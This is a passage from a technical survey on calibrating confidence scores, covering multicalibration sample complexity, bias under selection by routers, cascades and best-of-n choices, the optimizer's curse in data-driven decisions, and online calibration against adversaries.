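Practitioners use simpler precautions. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* enlarges the cells, for example by correcting all of a group's answers with a stated probability of at most v, instead of exactly v. It also stops when a correction no longer reduces the squared error on held-out data, or when the chosen cell is too small. Tax and colleagues use a similar stopping rule, and their method returns the original model if the first round increases the held-out error. Haimovich and colleagues confirm in experiments that boosting needs such a rule.

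### How many samples are necessary

For almost a decade, nobody knew how much of this data was necessary. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina and colleagues, 2026) settled the question up to logarithmic factors. It measures a predictor's error ε by the same sum over stated values that gave the bound α/γ on the expected calibration error after selection, using the group where that sum is largest. So ε can replace α in that bound. The learner receives independent samples from an unknown distribution and must reach error ε with a probability of at least 2/3, whatever the distribution. If the number of groups may grow as some fixed power of 1/ε, however small, about ε⁻³ samples are necessary and sufficient.

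Plain calibration needs only about ε⁻² samples, because it can be achieved by estimating the overall average to within ε and predicting that value every time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10⁴ samples for plain calibration and 10⁶ for multicalibration.

When the number of groups is fixed, the number of samples needed also grows only as ε⁻² as ε shrinks, although the constant can be large. Two groups such as "legal" and "Spanish" divide the inputs into four membership patterns, and the developer can estimate one average for each with about 4 × 10⁴ samples in total at ε = 0.01. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 patterns, and the same approach then needs about 10⁷ samples, more than the general method. The ε⁻² rate is therefore mainly useful for a handful of groups, or for groups that rarely overlap.

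#### The hard case

The proof that ε⁻³ samples are necessary uses a simple prediction problem with m equally common inputs, where m is roughly 1/ε. The inputs are ordered, and the true probability rises in steps from one to the next. Small variations in the heights of the steps, of order 1/m, encode a hidden string of bits. The class has few groups, but weighted combinations of them approximate every split of the inputs into those before some point and those after it.

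On this problem, a multicalibrated model has to be accurate. Because the true probabilities rise, any probability v that the model assigns is too high for the inputs before some point and too low for those after it. These errors can cancel in a model that is only calibrated, but multicalibration limits them because its groups separate the inputs before that point from those after it. A multicalibrated model's average distance from the true probabilities is therefore at most about log m times its multicalibration error.

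One can also recover the hidden bits from an accurate enough model. Collina and colleagues choose the possible strings so that any two give staircases that differ on average by at least a constant times 1/m. If the model's error is well below that, only one string's staircase is close to its predictions.

But finding the bits takes about m³ samples, because there are m inputs and telling apart two probabilities that differ by 1/m takes about m² observations of the same input. At ε = 0.01, this means about 100 inputs with 10,000 observations each. The formal proof is based on information instead. There are exponentially many possible strings, and each sample provides only about 1/m² units of information about which one is correct.

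#### Closing the gap from above

Earlier papers used different error measures, and Collina and colleagues converted their results to a common one. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Year | Result | Samples | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | ε⁻⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| 2022–23 | Methods from online learning and game theory | ε⁻⁴ | 10⁸ |
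| 2025 | Lower bound for predictors without randomness | ε⁻²·⁵ | 10⁵ |
| 2025 | Online algorithm, converted by Collina and colleagues to the batch setting | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ |
| 2026 | Lower bound of Collina and colleagues for all predictors | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ |

Methods built for another measure have worse rates after the conversion, and some algorithms newer than the original come out at ε⁻⁸ or ε⁻¹⁰. Switching to a squared version of the error doesn't reduce the data needed, even though the rate becomes ε⁻¹·⁵. A squared error of 0.0001 corresponds to an absolute error of 0.01, and 0.0001⁻¹·⁵ is again 10⁶.

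The method that reaches the ε⁻³ rate processes samples one at a time, adjusts its prediction rule after each outcome, and keeps the rule from every round. For each new input, the finished predictor picks one of these rules at random. With K possible confidence levels and n samples, rounding contributes an error of about 1/K and chance contributes about √(K/n). Both equal n^(−1/3) when K = n^(1/3), so a million samples support 100 confidence levels with an error of about 0.01. A drawback is that the same input can receive different confidence on different occasions, and no known method reaches the ε⁻³ rate without this randomness.

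Adding groups requires comparatively few extra samples, because the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from a thousand groups to a million doubles that logarithm.

Predicting more than one quantity takes more data. A hospital might want to predict the mean, variance and skewness (lopsidedness) of a patient's length of stay. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows why such quantities have to be calibrated together. Suppose one kind of patient always stays one day and another always stays two. The variance is zero within each kind but 1/4 when they are pooled in equal numbers. A model that predicts only the variance can't be right both for each kind separately and for the pool, but a model that also predicts the mean can distinguish the two kinds.

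Lu and colleagues prove that for k ≥ 2 quantities linked in this way, about ε^−(k+2) samples are necessary and sufficient. At ε = 0.01, that is about 10⁸ samples for a mean and the average absolute deviation from it, and about 10¹⁰ for the hospital's three quantities. Confidence in a yes-or-no outcome is a single quantity, so it still needs about ε⁻³ samples.

### What selection adds to the bill

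Suppose a developer wants the bias to stay below 5 percentage points under every rule in the class that selects at least 10% of inputs. The bound α/γ then requires ε = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and 0.005⁻³ is 8 million samples. The requirement falls to 64,000 samples for rules that select at least half of all inputs and rises to 8 billion for rules that select at least 1%, because each tenfold drop in the minimum selection rate multiplies it by a thousand.

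The 8 million samples are enough for calibration at every confidence level, on every group in a large class, for any distribution of inputs. A developer with a narrower goal may need far fewer. Suppose the developer knows that a customer will send only legal questions, and these are 10% of the traffic. About 1/0.05² = 400 marked legal answers are then enough to estimate the average bias on them, and a random sample of 4,000 questions contains about 400 legal ones. By the multiaccuracy formula, doing the same for a million groups of this size takes about 4,000 × ln(1,000,000), or 55,000 samples.

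Few developers have 8 million marked answers. The language-model studies below used thousands, so their evidence comes from tests on held-out data rather than the theorems.

### Results on language models

Language models' confidence estimates need some correction. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A user who brings only hard problems will therefore see more overconfidence than the average.

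It is less clear how much of the correction has to be specific to groups. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested models ranging from simple decision trees to fine-tuned language models with 90 million parameters, on tabular, image and text data. Models that were already calibrated tended to be fairly well multicalibrated too. Multicalibration helped poorly calibrated models, but ordinary calibration methods sometimes helped as much.

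The 2024 experiments in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* are consistent with this. They covered four language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and six question-answering datasets. The initial confidence came from asking a model whether the proposed answer was true or false. The experiments grouped prompts either by clustering similar ones or by using the model's own answers to yes-or-no questions about them.

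The improved multicalibration algorithm reduced the average squared error from 0.305 to 0.225 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A plain rescaling that ignored groups reduced it to 0.228. The basic algorithm, without the precautions against overfitting, did worse than plain calibration in bins on all six datasets.

Results by topic were similar. On legal questions, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between confidence and accuracy was about 36 points before correction. It fell to 22 points with plain calibration in bins, 10 with plain rescaling and 9 with multicalibration. Most of these models' overconfidence was apparently shared across topics, so a single correction for all topics removed most of it.

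A 2026 study by Fedorova and colleagues found larger gains from groups. They tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. They clustered each dataset's questions into 27 to 42 topic groups. They formed ten more groups by having a second language model answer questions about Qwen3-8B's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. The table gives squared errors on held-out questions.

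| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Plain calibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Plain calibration again accounts for most of the improvement, between 65% and 86%. The reasoning groups add more than the topic groups on three of the four datasets. Defining the reasoning groups by simple text features, such as the length of the reasoning and the frequency of words like "perhaps", instead of by the second model's judgements kept about 60% of their added benefit on those three datasets.

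Using groups makes a bigger difference on the worst topic, which matters most under selection. On PopQA, the typical gap on the worst topic was 66 points after plain calibration and 30 after multicalibration on topics. On MMLU, the gap fell from 25 points to 18. Part of the remaining gap is probably noise, because the smallest topics have only about 40 held-out answers spread over ten confidence bins, and chance alone could produce an apparent gap of around 15 points.

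Fedorova and colleagues also fitted the corrections on one dataset and applied them to another, which resembles a selector sending questions unlike those in the calibration data. In 3 of the 12 pairings, the topic corrections were worse than no correction. The largest failure came from fitting on PopQA, where the model is right 21% of the time, and testing on MMLU, where it is right 83% of the time. The topic corrections raised the squared error from 0.233 to 0.432. Corrections using only reasoning groups raised it to 0.240, and they beat the uncorrected scores in the other 11 pairings. Signs of doubt in the reasoning apparently mean much the same thing in both datasets, whereas a PopQA topic may have no counterpart in MMLU.

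### Results on deployed systems

The largest published deployment is at Meta, where Tax and colleagues report that their method runs on hundreds of models and produces over a million predictions a second. They first tested it on 11 public datasets of between 11,000 and 3.2 million records, with outcomes such as income, loan default and mortgage approval. They measured calibration error in the group with the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration. The method reduced this error by 56% on average without a list of groups to protect, compared with 10% for a standard calibration method and 1% for the original multicalibration algorithm.

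The advantage was much smaller on a short list of groups specified in advance. The average reductions there were 54% for Meta's method, 51% for a competing boosting method and 36% for the original algorithm, though only the two competitors had the list. The first comparison is more relevant to selection, because a developer rarely knows the selector's rule.

Tax and colleagues then evaluated 147 models serving live traffic. They ran randomised online tests on 27 models that already used a plain rescaling. For 24 of these, the multicalibrated version was significantly better and replaced the existing one. On another platform, expected calibration error fell for 86% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 54%. These figures cover all traffic together, so they don't show how well each model was calibrated on particular groups.

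In a tenth of the 120 models, calibration error rose by about 8% or more. The researchers examined a sample of the worst results and traced most of the problems to mistakes in how engineers had set up the data. In some cases, the training and test data clearly came from different populations.

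## Selection by the confidence scores themselves: routers and best-of-many choices

Many systems select by confidence. A router may keep a small model's high-confidence answers and forward the other inputs to a larger model. A coding assistant may generate dozens of solutions and submit the one with the highest score. If the rule uses only an input's own score, ordinary calibration is enough to keep confidence accurate on the selected inputs, without calibrating within groups. If the rule compares several scores, the system can be overconfident even when every score is perfectly calibrated.

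### Thresholds

Suppose a router keeps every answer that a model gives at least 90% confidence. This rule depends only on the score, so it keeps either all or none of the answers with the same score. The accuracy at each remaining score therefore doesn't change. If the rule keeps a share γ of all answers, each remaining score becomes 1/γ times as common among the kept answers.

Write P(v) for the share of inputs with score v, and err(v) for the gap between v and the accuracy at v. The expected calibration error is the sum of P(v) · err(v) over all scores. After selection it is

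ECE on the selected inputs = (1/γ) · Σ P(v) · err(v) ≤ ECE/γ,

where the sum now runs over the kept scores only. With an ECE of 0.02, a router that keeps a quarter of all answers can face a calibration error of at most 8 percentage points. If the model is perfectly calibrated, it stays so at every threshold.

This bound looks like the earlier α/γ, but it requires only plain calibration, which takes far less data than multicalibration. However, it covers fewer selection rules. For example, a router that keeps legal questions scored at 90% or more uses the topic as well as the score, so the developer again needs "legal" in the group class.

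### The best of n independent inputs

Now suppose a selector draws n independent inputs from the original distribution and sends the one with the highest score. Write F(v) for the share of inputs that score at most v. Ignoring ties, an input with score v wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability F(v)ⁿ⁻¹. The winner could have been any of the n draws, so the density ratio is

w(x) = n · F(p(x))ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ n.

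This ratio depends on x only through its score, so accuracy at each score is again unchanged. No score becomes more than n times as common, and therefore

ECE on the winners ≤ n · ECE.

Breaking ties at random gives the same limit. With an ECE of 0.01, the bound is 10 percentage points for the best of 10 and too loose to rule anything out for the best of 100.

Real errors can come close to this bound if they occur at the highest confidence scores. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated except on one input in a thousand. It gives these inputs its highest score, 99%, and is always wrong on them. Its ECE is about 0.001. The highest-scoring of 100 inputs is one of these bad ones 9.5% of the time, so the calibration error on the selected inputs is about 0.094, or 95 times the original.

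### Many answers to one question

In the system of Zhuang and colleagues, accuracy at scores of 80–90% fell from 92% for single answers to 78% for the best of 32. This drop does not fit this analysis, because accuracy at a given score shouldn't change when the inputs are independent. But the 32 candidates were answers to the same question, so their scores carried information about one another.

Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. Answers scored at 80% are equally common on both kinds, and they are always right on easy questions and right 60% of the time on hard ones. The score is then calibrated, because (100 + 60) / 2 = 80. Each rival answer has a 50% chance of scoring above 80% on an easy question but only a 10% chance on a hard one, so an 80% answer that beats its rivals is more likely to come from a hard question. If it beats one rival, the odds that the question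 is easy are 0.5 to 0.9, and the answer is right 74% of the time. If it beats seven, the odds are 0.5⁷ to 0.9⁷, and it is right only 61% of the time.

Zhuang and colleagues prove the general version. If easier questions have higher accuracy at every score and also tend to produce higher scores, then the accuracy of a winner with a given score never rises as the number of candidates grows. Their data fit this explanation. When they grouped questions by the average score of the competing candidates, a rough measure of how easy a question was, answers scored at 80–90% were right 76% of the time on the hardest third, 93% on the middle third and 98% on the easiest.

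The experiments paired models that wrote answers with models that scored them, and calibrated the scores on individual answers before any selection. When the winning answer was chosen from 16 candidates, its score was overconfident on average in 111 of 113 pairs. The calibration gap grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs.

This matters for an operator who accepts only answers that score above a threshold, set so that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong. Zhuang and colleagues set such thresholds using individual answers, with a statistical test at the 95% level, and then applied them to the best of 16 answers. The error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 pairs. When they set the thresholds using the winning answers instead, the error rate exceeded 5% in none of the pairs.

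They also prove that calibration survives selection under a certain condition. Let T be everything besides the score that helps decide whether the system returns an answer, such as the scores of rival candidates. If accuracy equals the stated probability for every combination of score and T, the model stays calibrated under any selection rule based on the score and T. This condition is multicalibration with groups defined by T.

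Real data can't cover every combination, so the practical method is a regression that predicts whether the winner is right from the winner's score, the average score of all candidates and the number of candidates. On best-of-N selection, overconfidence ranged from 0.8 to 14.6 points before this correction and from −1.2 to 0.3 points after it. But corrections fitted on one distribution of questions left up to 6.1 points of overconfidence on unseen datasets.

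### Two calibrated models and an overconfident router

Competition between models causes a similar problem, even without any noise. Suppose queries of types A and B are equally common, and a router sends each query to whichever of two models has the higher confidence.

| Query type | Model 1 confidence | Model 1 accuracy | Model 2 confidence | Model 2 accuracy | Router picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
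| A | 70% | 90% | 80% | 80% | Model 2 |
| B | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% | Model 1 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Model 1 assigns 70% confidence to every query and answers (90 + 50) / 2 = 70% of them correctly, while Model 2's confidence matches its accuracy on each type. But the router's average confidence is (80 + 70) / 2 = 75%, and its accuracy is (80 + 50) / 2 = 65%. Either model alone would be 70% accurate, so the router makes the system less accurate as well as overconfident. A router that used the true accuracies would choose the other model for each type and reach 75%.

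The threshold bound doesn't apply because the router sends Model 1 a query only when Model 2's score is below 70%. This rule selects only type B queries. Model 1 is overconfident on these queries, but its score can't distinguish them from type A.

### Correcting each model where it wins

The remedy is to add the winning sets to the group class. One winning set contains the inputs on which Model 1 has the highest confidence, and the other contains those on which Model 2 does. Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues developed this method in *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization* (2024) for forecasts that feed into decisions, such as predicted returns used to choose a portfolio. A system that always follows the model with the highest predicted payoff will tend to overestimate its payoff, even if each model's forecasts are unbiased. Their algorithm therefore corrects every model on every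 winning set, including those of other models.

In the example, the router initially sends A to Model 2 and B to Model 1. The correction raises Model 1's confidence from 70% to 90% on A and lowers it from 70% to 50% on B. Model 2 needs no correction. The router now sends A to Model 1 and B to Model 2, and its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

Correcting Model 1 only where the router chooses it would also make the router's confidence honest, but would make the router less useful. Model 1's confidence would fall to 50% on type B and stay at 70% on type A. The router would then always choose Model 2, with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the correction would not reveal that Model 1 is the better choice for type A.

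The correction also changed the groups. Model 1 won on B before and wins on A afterwards. In a larger problem, a model could be wrong on its new winning set in a way that no earlier check detected, so the algorithm has to recompute the sets and check again. Each correction could create a new problem, so it isn't obvious that this process ever ends.

The squared-error argument from the basic multicalibration algorithm rules this out. Suppose a set contains a share μ of inputs, a model's average bias there is Δ, and μ|Δ| exceeds a tolerance α. Correcting the bias lowers that model's squared error by μΔ², which is at least (μΔ)² and so more than α². The calculation holds for any set, however the algorithm came to choose it. Each model's squared error starts at no more than 1, so k models need at most k/α² corrections in total, or 20,000 for two models at α = 0.01. (In the round-by-round setting,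 such prediction-dependent groups make calibration provably harder.)

When the algorithm stops, each model contributes at most α to the gap between the router's average confidence and its accuracy, so with k models the gap is at most kα. At α = 0.01, that is 2 percentage points for two models and 10 for ten. To calibrate the router at each confidence level, the developer also has to split the winning sets by score.

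Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with four or five models, each good at predicting a different quantity or subgroup. In all four experiments the predicted payoff converged to the actual one, and in three the combined system reached the best possible payoff. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) applies a related idea to a hospital that uses predicted risks to decide whom to treat. Each group consists of the patients for whom the hospital would choose a given action.

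### The optimizer's curse

The overconfident router is an example of the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits the term to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, trace the same effect to auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize, and to managers' disappointment with the projects they select. The same can happen to an agent that follows the plan it rates most likely to succeed.

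The classic version comes from random noise. Suppose ten options all have a true success rate of 50%, and each estimate is unbiased with a typical error of 5 points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 58% on average. The usual remedy, sample splitting, is to choose the option with one dataset and estimate its success rate with another. The new estimate still has random error, but the choice doesn't bias it upward.

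Sample splitting fails if the errors are systematic. In the router example, Model 1 gives A and B the same confidence. A new model of the same kind, fitted to fresh data, would do the same and repeat the 20-point overestimate on B.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, argue that researchers have widely overlooked this. They reviewed 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement came from a model's predictions, and in 35 this was the same model used to choose the decision. The most common defence, offered in 25 papers, was that the model was accurate, while seven papers cited calibration.

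Bastani and colleagues give a simple case in which accuracy and sample splitting both fail. A drug's benefit rises in a straight line with the dose, up to 99% of the maximum dose, and then drops steeply to zero at the maximum. A researcher fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data from randomly chosen doses. The line fits almost perfectly on average, with a mean squared error of about 0.3% of the squared peak benefit. But the line is highest at the maximum dose, where it predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit and the true benefit is zero. A second line fitted to separate data would make the same prediction. They also construct a case where the model family contains the truth and the systematic error comes from regularisation, the standard practice of shrinking a model's coefficients to prevent overfitting.

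#### A simulation with no possible gain

The main test concerns refugee resettlement, in which agencies assign refugees to cities. Earlier studies had proposed using machine learning to predict where each person is most likely to find work, and estimated that better matching would raise employment by 22–75%.

Bastani and colleagues built a simulated version with 43 locations, matched to published statistics on refugees in the United States. A person's chance of employment was the average of a personal component and a location component. Some people were more employable and some places had more jobs, but nobody was especially suited to a particular place. As long as every place was filled to capacity, every assignment gave the same expected employment rate.

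They trained three kinds of prediction model, each on 33,000 simulated refugees who had been assigned to locations at random. They then used each model to assign 1,000 new refugees to the locations with the best predicted outcomes, subject to capacity, and recorded the employment gain that the model predicted. They did this 250 times for each model, with new refugees each time and no retraining. The predicted gains reached around 60%, although the true gain was always zero. Gradient-boosted trees had the largest bias, while a penalised logistic regression and a type of random forest had moderate bias.

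Some earlier work had checked such gains using additional models trained on random resamples of the training data. In the simulation, this check did not reduce the logistic regression's false gain and only partly reduced the boosted trees' gain. It removed most of the random forest's bias, but not in other versions of the simulation. The simulation did not include full sample splitting, which the theoretical examples cover.

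#### The missing condition

Let R(x, t) be the model's error for person x in place t, meaning the predicted chance of employment minus the true one. Bastani and colleagues show that if the evaluation model is independent of the assignment, the bias in the predicted employment rate is exactly

the average of R(x, t) over the person–place pairs that the assignment selects.

The reweighting identity applies here too, with the assignment as the selector. The models were accurate and calibrated on the historical mix of pairs, but the optimizer chose a different mix, favouring pairs whose predictions were too high. Multiaccuracy on the selected pairs would have prevented the false gains. It requires the average prediction to equal the average outcome among people in the places the algorithm recommends for them.

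Researchers can check this if past assignments were random, because some people will have gone to the recommended place by chance. A standard estimator called augmented inverse probability weighting takes the model's predicted employment rate and corrects it by the model's average error on those people, giving more weight to those whose match was less likely. But there are few such people. If the 43 places were equally large, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone to the recommended one. With employment around 34%, chance alone would typically move the employment rate in a group of 23 by about 10 percentage points.

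One response, which the 2025 paper proposes, is to choose policies that trade some expected gain for a better chance of a statistically significant result. The policies that are easiest to confirm stay close to the historical assignment, which also keeps the density ratio small.

#### The real refugee data

The simulation shows that the evaluation method can report gains where none exist, but not that the gains reported for real refugees were false. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), some of whom wrote the original 2018 proposal, reanalyzed the real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. Observed employment was 33.7%, and the original models predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points. The augmented estimator gave a gain of 9.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.5 to 23.6. An estimator that used no model predictions gave 14.2 points,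 with an interval from −0.4 to 28.8.

Pooling the smallest locations narrowed the intervals. The two estimates were then 14.6 and 17.7 points, both significantly above zero, compared with a model prediction of 12.5. On a newer dataset, the models predicted 8.4 points. The augmented estimator gave 8.5, and the model-free one gave 4.3 with an interval that included zero.

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's curse did not drive the original results. They suggest that regularisation made their models underestimate how much the right location matters, which would offset the curse. The estimates support a real gain, but the intervals are too wide to establish its size. A model-based figure could still be several points too high, undetected in these data.

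### Cascades of language models

The simplest confidence-based router for language models is a cascade, in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over if the small model's confidence is low. In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) tested a calibrated cascade of a 4-billion-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model on 75,000 search queries from a photo-management system. The models had to extract details such as the camera, lens and aperture from each query.

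Kotte measured the small model's uncertainty by the gap between its most likely next word-piece and the runner-up, averaged over the answer. He fitted a curve to 22,500 labelled queries to convert this gap into a probability of error, and used another 15,000 queries to set the threshold. The fit reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.12 to 0.03. On the remaining 37,500 queries, the cascade scored 0.91 on F1, a standard accuracy measure for extraction, compared with 0.932 for the large model alone. Its reported cost was 31% lower than the large model's.

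That saving is probably overstated. The reported costs imply that the cascade escalated about 53% of queries and that the cost of each escalated query covers only the large model. But the small model has to run on every query to produce the score. Including its cost for the escalated queries reduces the saving to about 13%.

The threshold bound applies to the answers the cascade keeps. With an ECE of 0.03 and 47% of queries kept, their calibration error is at most about 6 points. The escalated queries are less straightforward, because the small model's score selects the large model's inputs. Kotte's proof that a threshold is the cheapest rule assumes that the large model does as well on these queries as on all queries. In this test it nearly did, with an F1 of 0.928 on escalated queries.

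Other cascades do not meet this assumption. Zhuang and colleagues studied seven pairs of models in which the smaller model escalated 30% of decisions to the larger one. Even after conventional calibration, the larger model was overconfident on the escalated decisions by 2.3 to 8.4 points. The smaller model's low confidence was evidence that a decision was hard, and the larger model's confidence didn't fully reflect that evidence. Fitting a separate calibration curve for each range of the smaller model's confidence brought the gap to within 0.6 points of zero.

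The gaps were larger, up to 16 points, when a single model answered confident cases directly and reasoned at length about the rest. The effect can also reverse, as on some reasoning tasks where low initial confidence identified the questions that benefited most from more computation.

### Routing across languages

A calibrated score estimates how likely the small model is to be wrong, but not whether a larger model would be right. Suppose the small model has a 40% chance of answering one query correctly and the large model 45%, while on another query the chances are 60% and 95%. A router that escalates queries scoring below 50% gains 5 percentage points on the first query but misses a gain of 35 points on the second.

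In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured how well confidence predicts the benefit of escalation. They tested three pairs of models, each with a small model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a larger one of 3 to 4 billion from the same family. They collected 42,288 predictions on multiple-choice tasks in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They defined confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options, and the router escalated the half of the queries with the smallest gaps.

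This improved accuracy over escalating a random half by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points on reading comprehension and by 2.5 to 5.6 points on topic classification. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, two of the three pairs showed no significant improvement and the third gained 1.1 points. The small models were wrong on 63–86% of the reasoning questions in their most confident fifth. Low confidence was barely better than chance at identifying the errors that the large model would correct.

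Using a single threshold for all languages also led to unequal rates of escalation to the large model. In the most extreme case, two languages' rates differed by 30 percentage points. English received the fewest escalations in five of nine settings, with an average rate of 44%. Giving every language the same escalation quota removed the disparity, and overall accuracy showed no statistically significant change in seven of the nine settings.

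Equal quotas don't make confidence match accuracy in each language, however. That requires calibration with the languages as groups, and even a calibrated router might escalate some languages more often because the small model is worse at them. These results come from small models, so the effects may differ in size in current frontier systems.

### How much can a router gain?

The optimizer's curse can also affect the evaluation of routers. A common method compares the best single model on a test set with an ideal router, which always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. The best model was probably a little lucky on that test set, so the comparison tends to understate the ideal router's advantage. An ordinary confidence interval also doesn't account for the researcher choosing the model after seeing the results.

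Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, corrected for this by computing intervals for every model and for the ideal router, wide enough that all of them hold at once with 95% confidence. The result is therefore valid whichever model turns out best. They tested eight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 200 to 300 questions from each of four benchmarks. The last three columns are in percentage points.

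| Benchmark | Best single model | Ideal router | Ordinary interval for the gap | Valid interval for the gap | Gain of best real router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3% | 97.0% | 6.6–13.6 | 1.6–18.1 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 65.7% | 93.7% | 23.0–33.4 | 16.2–39.3 | 2.6 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 66.0% | 86.0% | 14.7–26.2 | 4.1–35.6 | 1.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.7% | 91.3% | 25.5–36.2 | 18.1–42.6 | 2.3 |

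The valid intervals are about twice as wide or more, but all of them exclude zero, so the models get different questions right on every benchmark. The best real router, which saw only the question, achieved between 7.5% and 14.4% of the ideal gain. After a similar correction for choosing among 11 routing policies, there was not enough evidence that even the best policy beat the best single model.

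The ideal router is a very demanding standard because its score includes lucky guesses. If eight models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time. Much of the gap on the three multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore be out of reach for any router that has to choose before seeing the answers.

Another approach, *RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), sends each query to a set of models rather than one and combines their answers. It uses labelled queries to choose a score threshold at which the set misses every correct model on at most a share α of new queries. If no model is right, the correct response is to abstain. With seven candidate models and four benchmarks, *RACER* raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points over the routers it built on. It could also beat combining all seven models, with up to 58.6% fewer model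 calls.

The guarantee assumes that new queries come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, but users can alter their queries to change where a router sends them, and the labelled queries may then no longer be representative. The guarantee is also an average over that distribution, so a customer who asks about only one topic may get little protection.

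## Selectors that adapt round by round

If a developer calibrates a model only once, a selector can keep sending a question that the model gets wrong with high confidence, such as the one about the invented court case. An online forecaster learns each outcome and adjusts, so it would lower its confidence as the failures accumulated. It doesn't need data from an original distribution to do this, so online guarantees also cover rare and invented inputs.

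### The online game

Each round has four steps:

1. The selector picks an input, knowing everything that happened in earlier rounds.
2. The forecaster decides how likely it is to state each possible probability.
3. It draws the probability it actually states from that distribution.
4. The outcome becomes known: 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong.

*Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) allows for an opponent that sets the outcomes as well as the inputs. The opponent may know the past and the distribution from step 2, but not the draw in step 3.

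Write p_t for the stated probability in round t and y_t for the outcome. The total error after T rounds is

Err = Σ_v | Σ_{t: p_t = v} (p_t − y_t) |.

Dividing by T gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over the rounds played. Those rounds contain exactly the inputs the selector supplied, so a small error means the confidence estimates are well calibrated on those inputs, and we don't need to estimate a density ratio. For multicalibration, the inner sum counts only rounds whose input belongs to a group g, and the error is the largest across groups.

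### Why the forecaster has to randomise

If the forecaster doesn't randomise, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance and set the outcome to 1 when the forecast is below 50% and to 0 otherwise. Forecasts below 50% then have an observed frequency of 100%, and all others have a frequency of zero. Whatever non-random method the forecaster uses, the gap between forecast and outcome is at least 50 percentage points in every round.

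A selector that only picks inputs can do the same if it has some questions that the model answers correctly with confidence below 50% and others that the model answers wrongly with confidence of 50% or more. If the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, the two kinds of question can't both exist. Picking inputs is therefore less powerful than setting outcomes, and online guarantees protect against both.

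Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised forecaster can make its ECE tend to zero against any opponent that chooses each outcome without knowing the forecaster's random draw.

A simple method shows how this is possible. The forecaster uses a grid of values and tracks the surplus at each one, which is the number of right answers so far minus the number that forecast predicted. A 0% forecast can't have a shortfall and a 100% forecast can't have a surplus. So either some value is exactly in balance and the forecaster can state it, or a surplus turns into a shortfall between two neighbouring values.

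Suppose the surplus is +6 at 50% and −3 at 60%. The forecaster states 50% with probability 1/3 and 60% with probability 2/3. The sum of the squared surpluses then grows on average by 0.59 if the answer is right and by 0.72 if it is wrong. The opponent's choice hardly matters because either outcome increases the imbalance at one value and reduces it at the other. If the forecaster had stated 50% without randomizing, a right answer would have added 6.25. With a fine enough grid, this slow growth brings the ECE close to zero over many rounds.

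The forecaster loses all of this protection if the opponent sees the draw before choosing the outcome. The opponent can then make the answer right when the forecaster states 50% and wrong when the forecaster states 60%, which adds 4.7 per round on average. The threshold rule also works again, because the opponent can apply it to the value drawn.

A less demanding definition of calibration avoids the problem. A forecaster that alternates between 49% and 51% against the threshold rule is off by about 50 points at each value, but half of its answers are right. If the error measure treats 49% and 51% as nearly the same forecast, the forecaster's error is small. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) proves that a forecaster can keep the error small on any sequence, including those produced by feedback loops or adversaries, if the calibration measure varies continuously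 with the forecast.

The opponent can rarely use the draw on factual questions, because the answer is already right or wrong when the user reads the confidence. The opponent has more opportunity to use it when people act on a forecast in ways that change the outcome.

### How fast the error can fall

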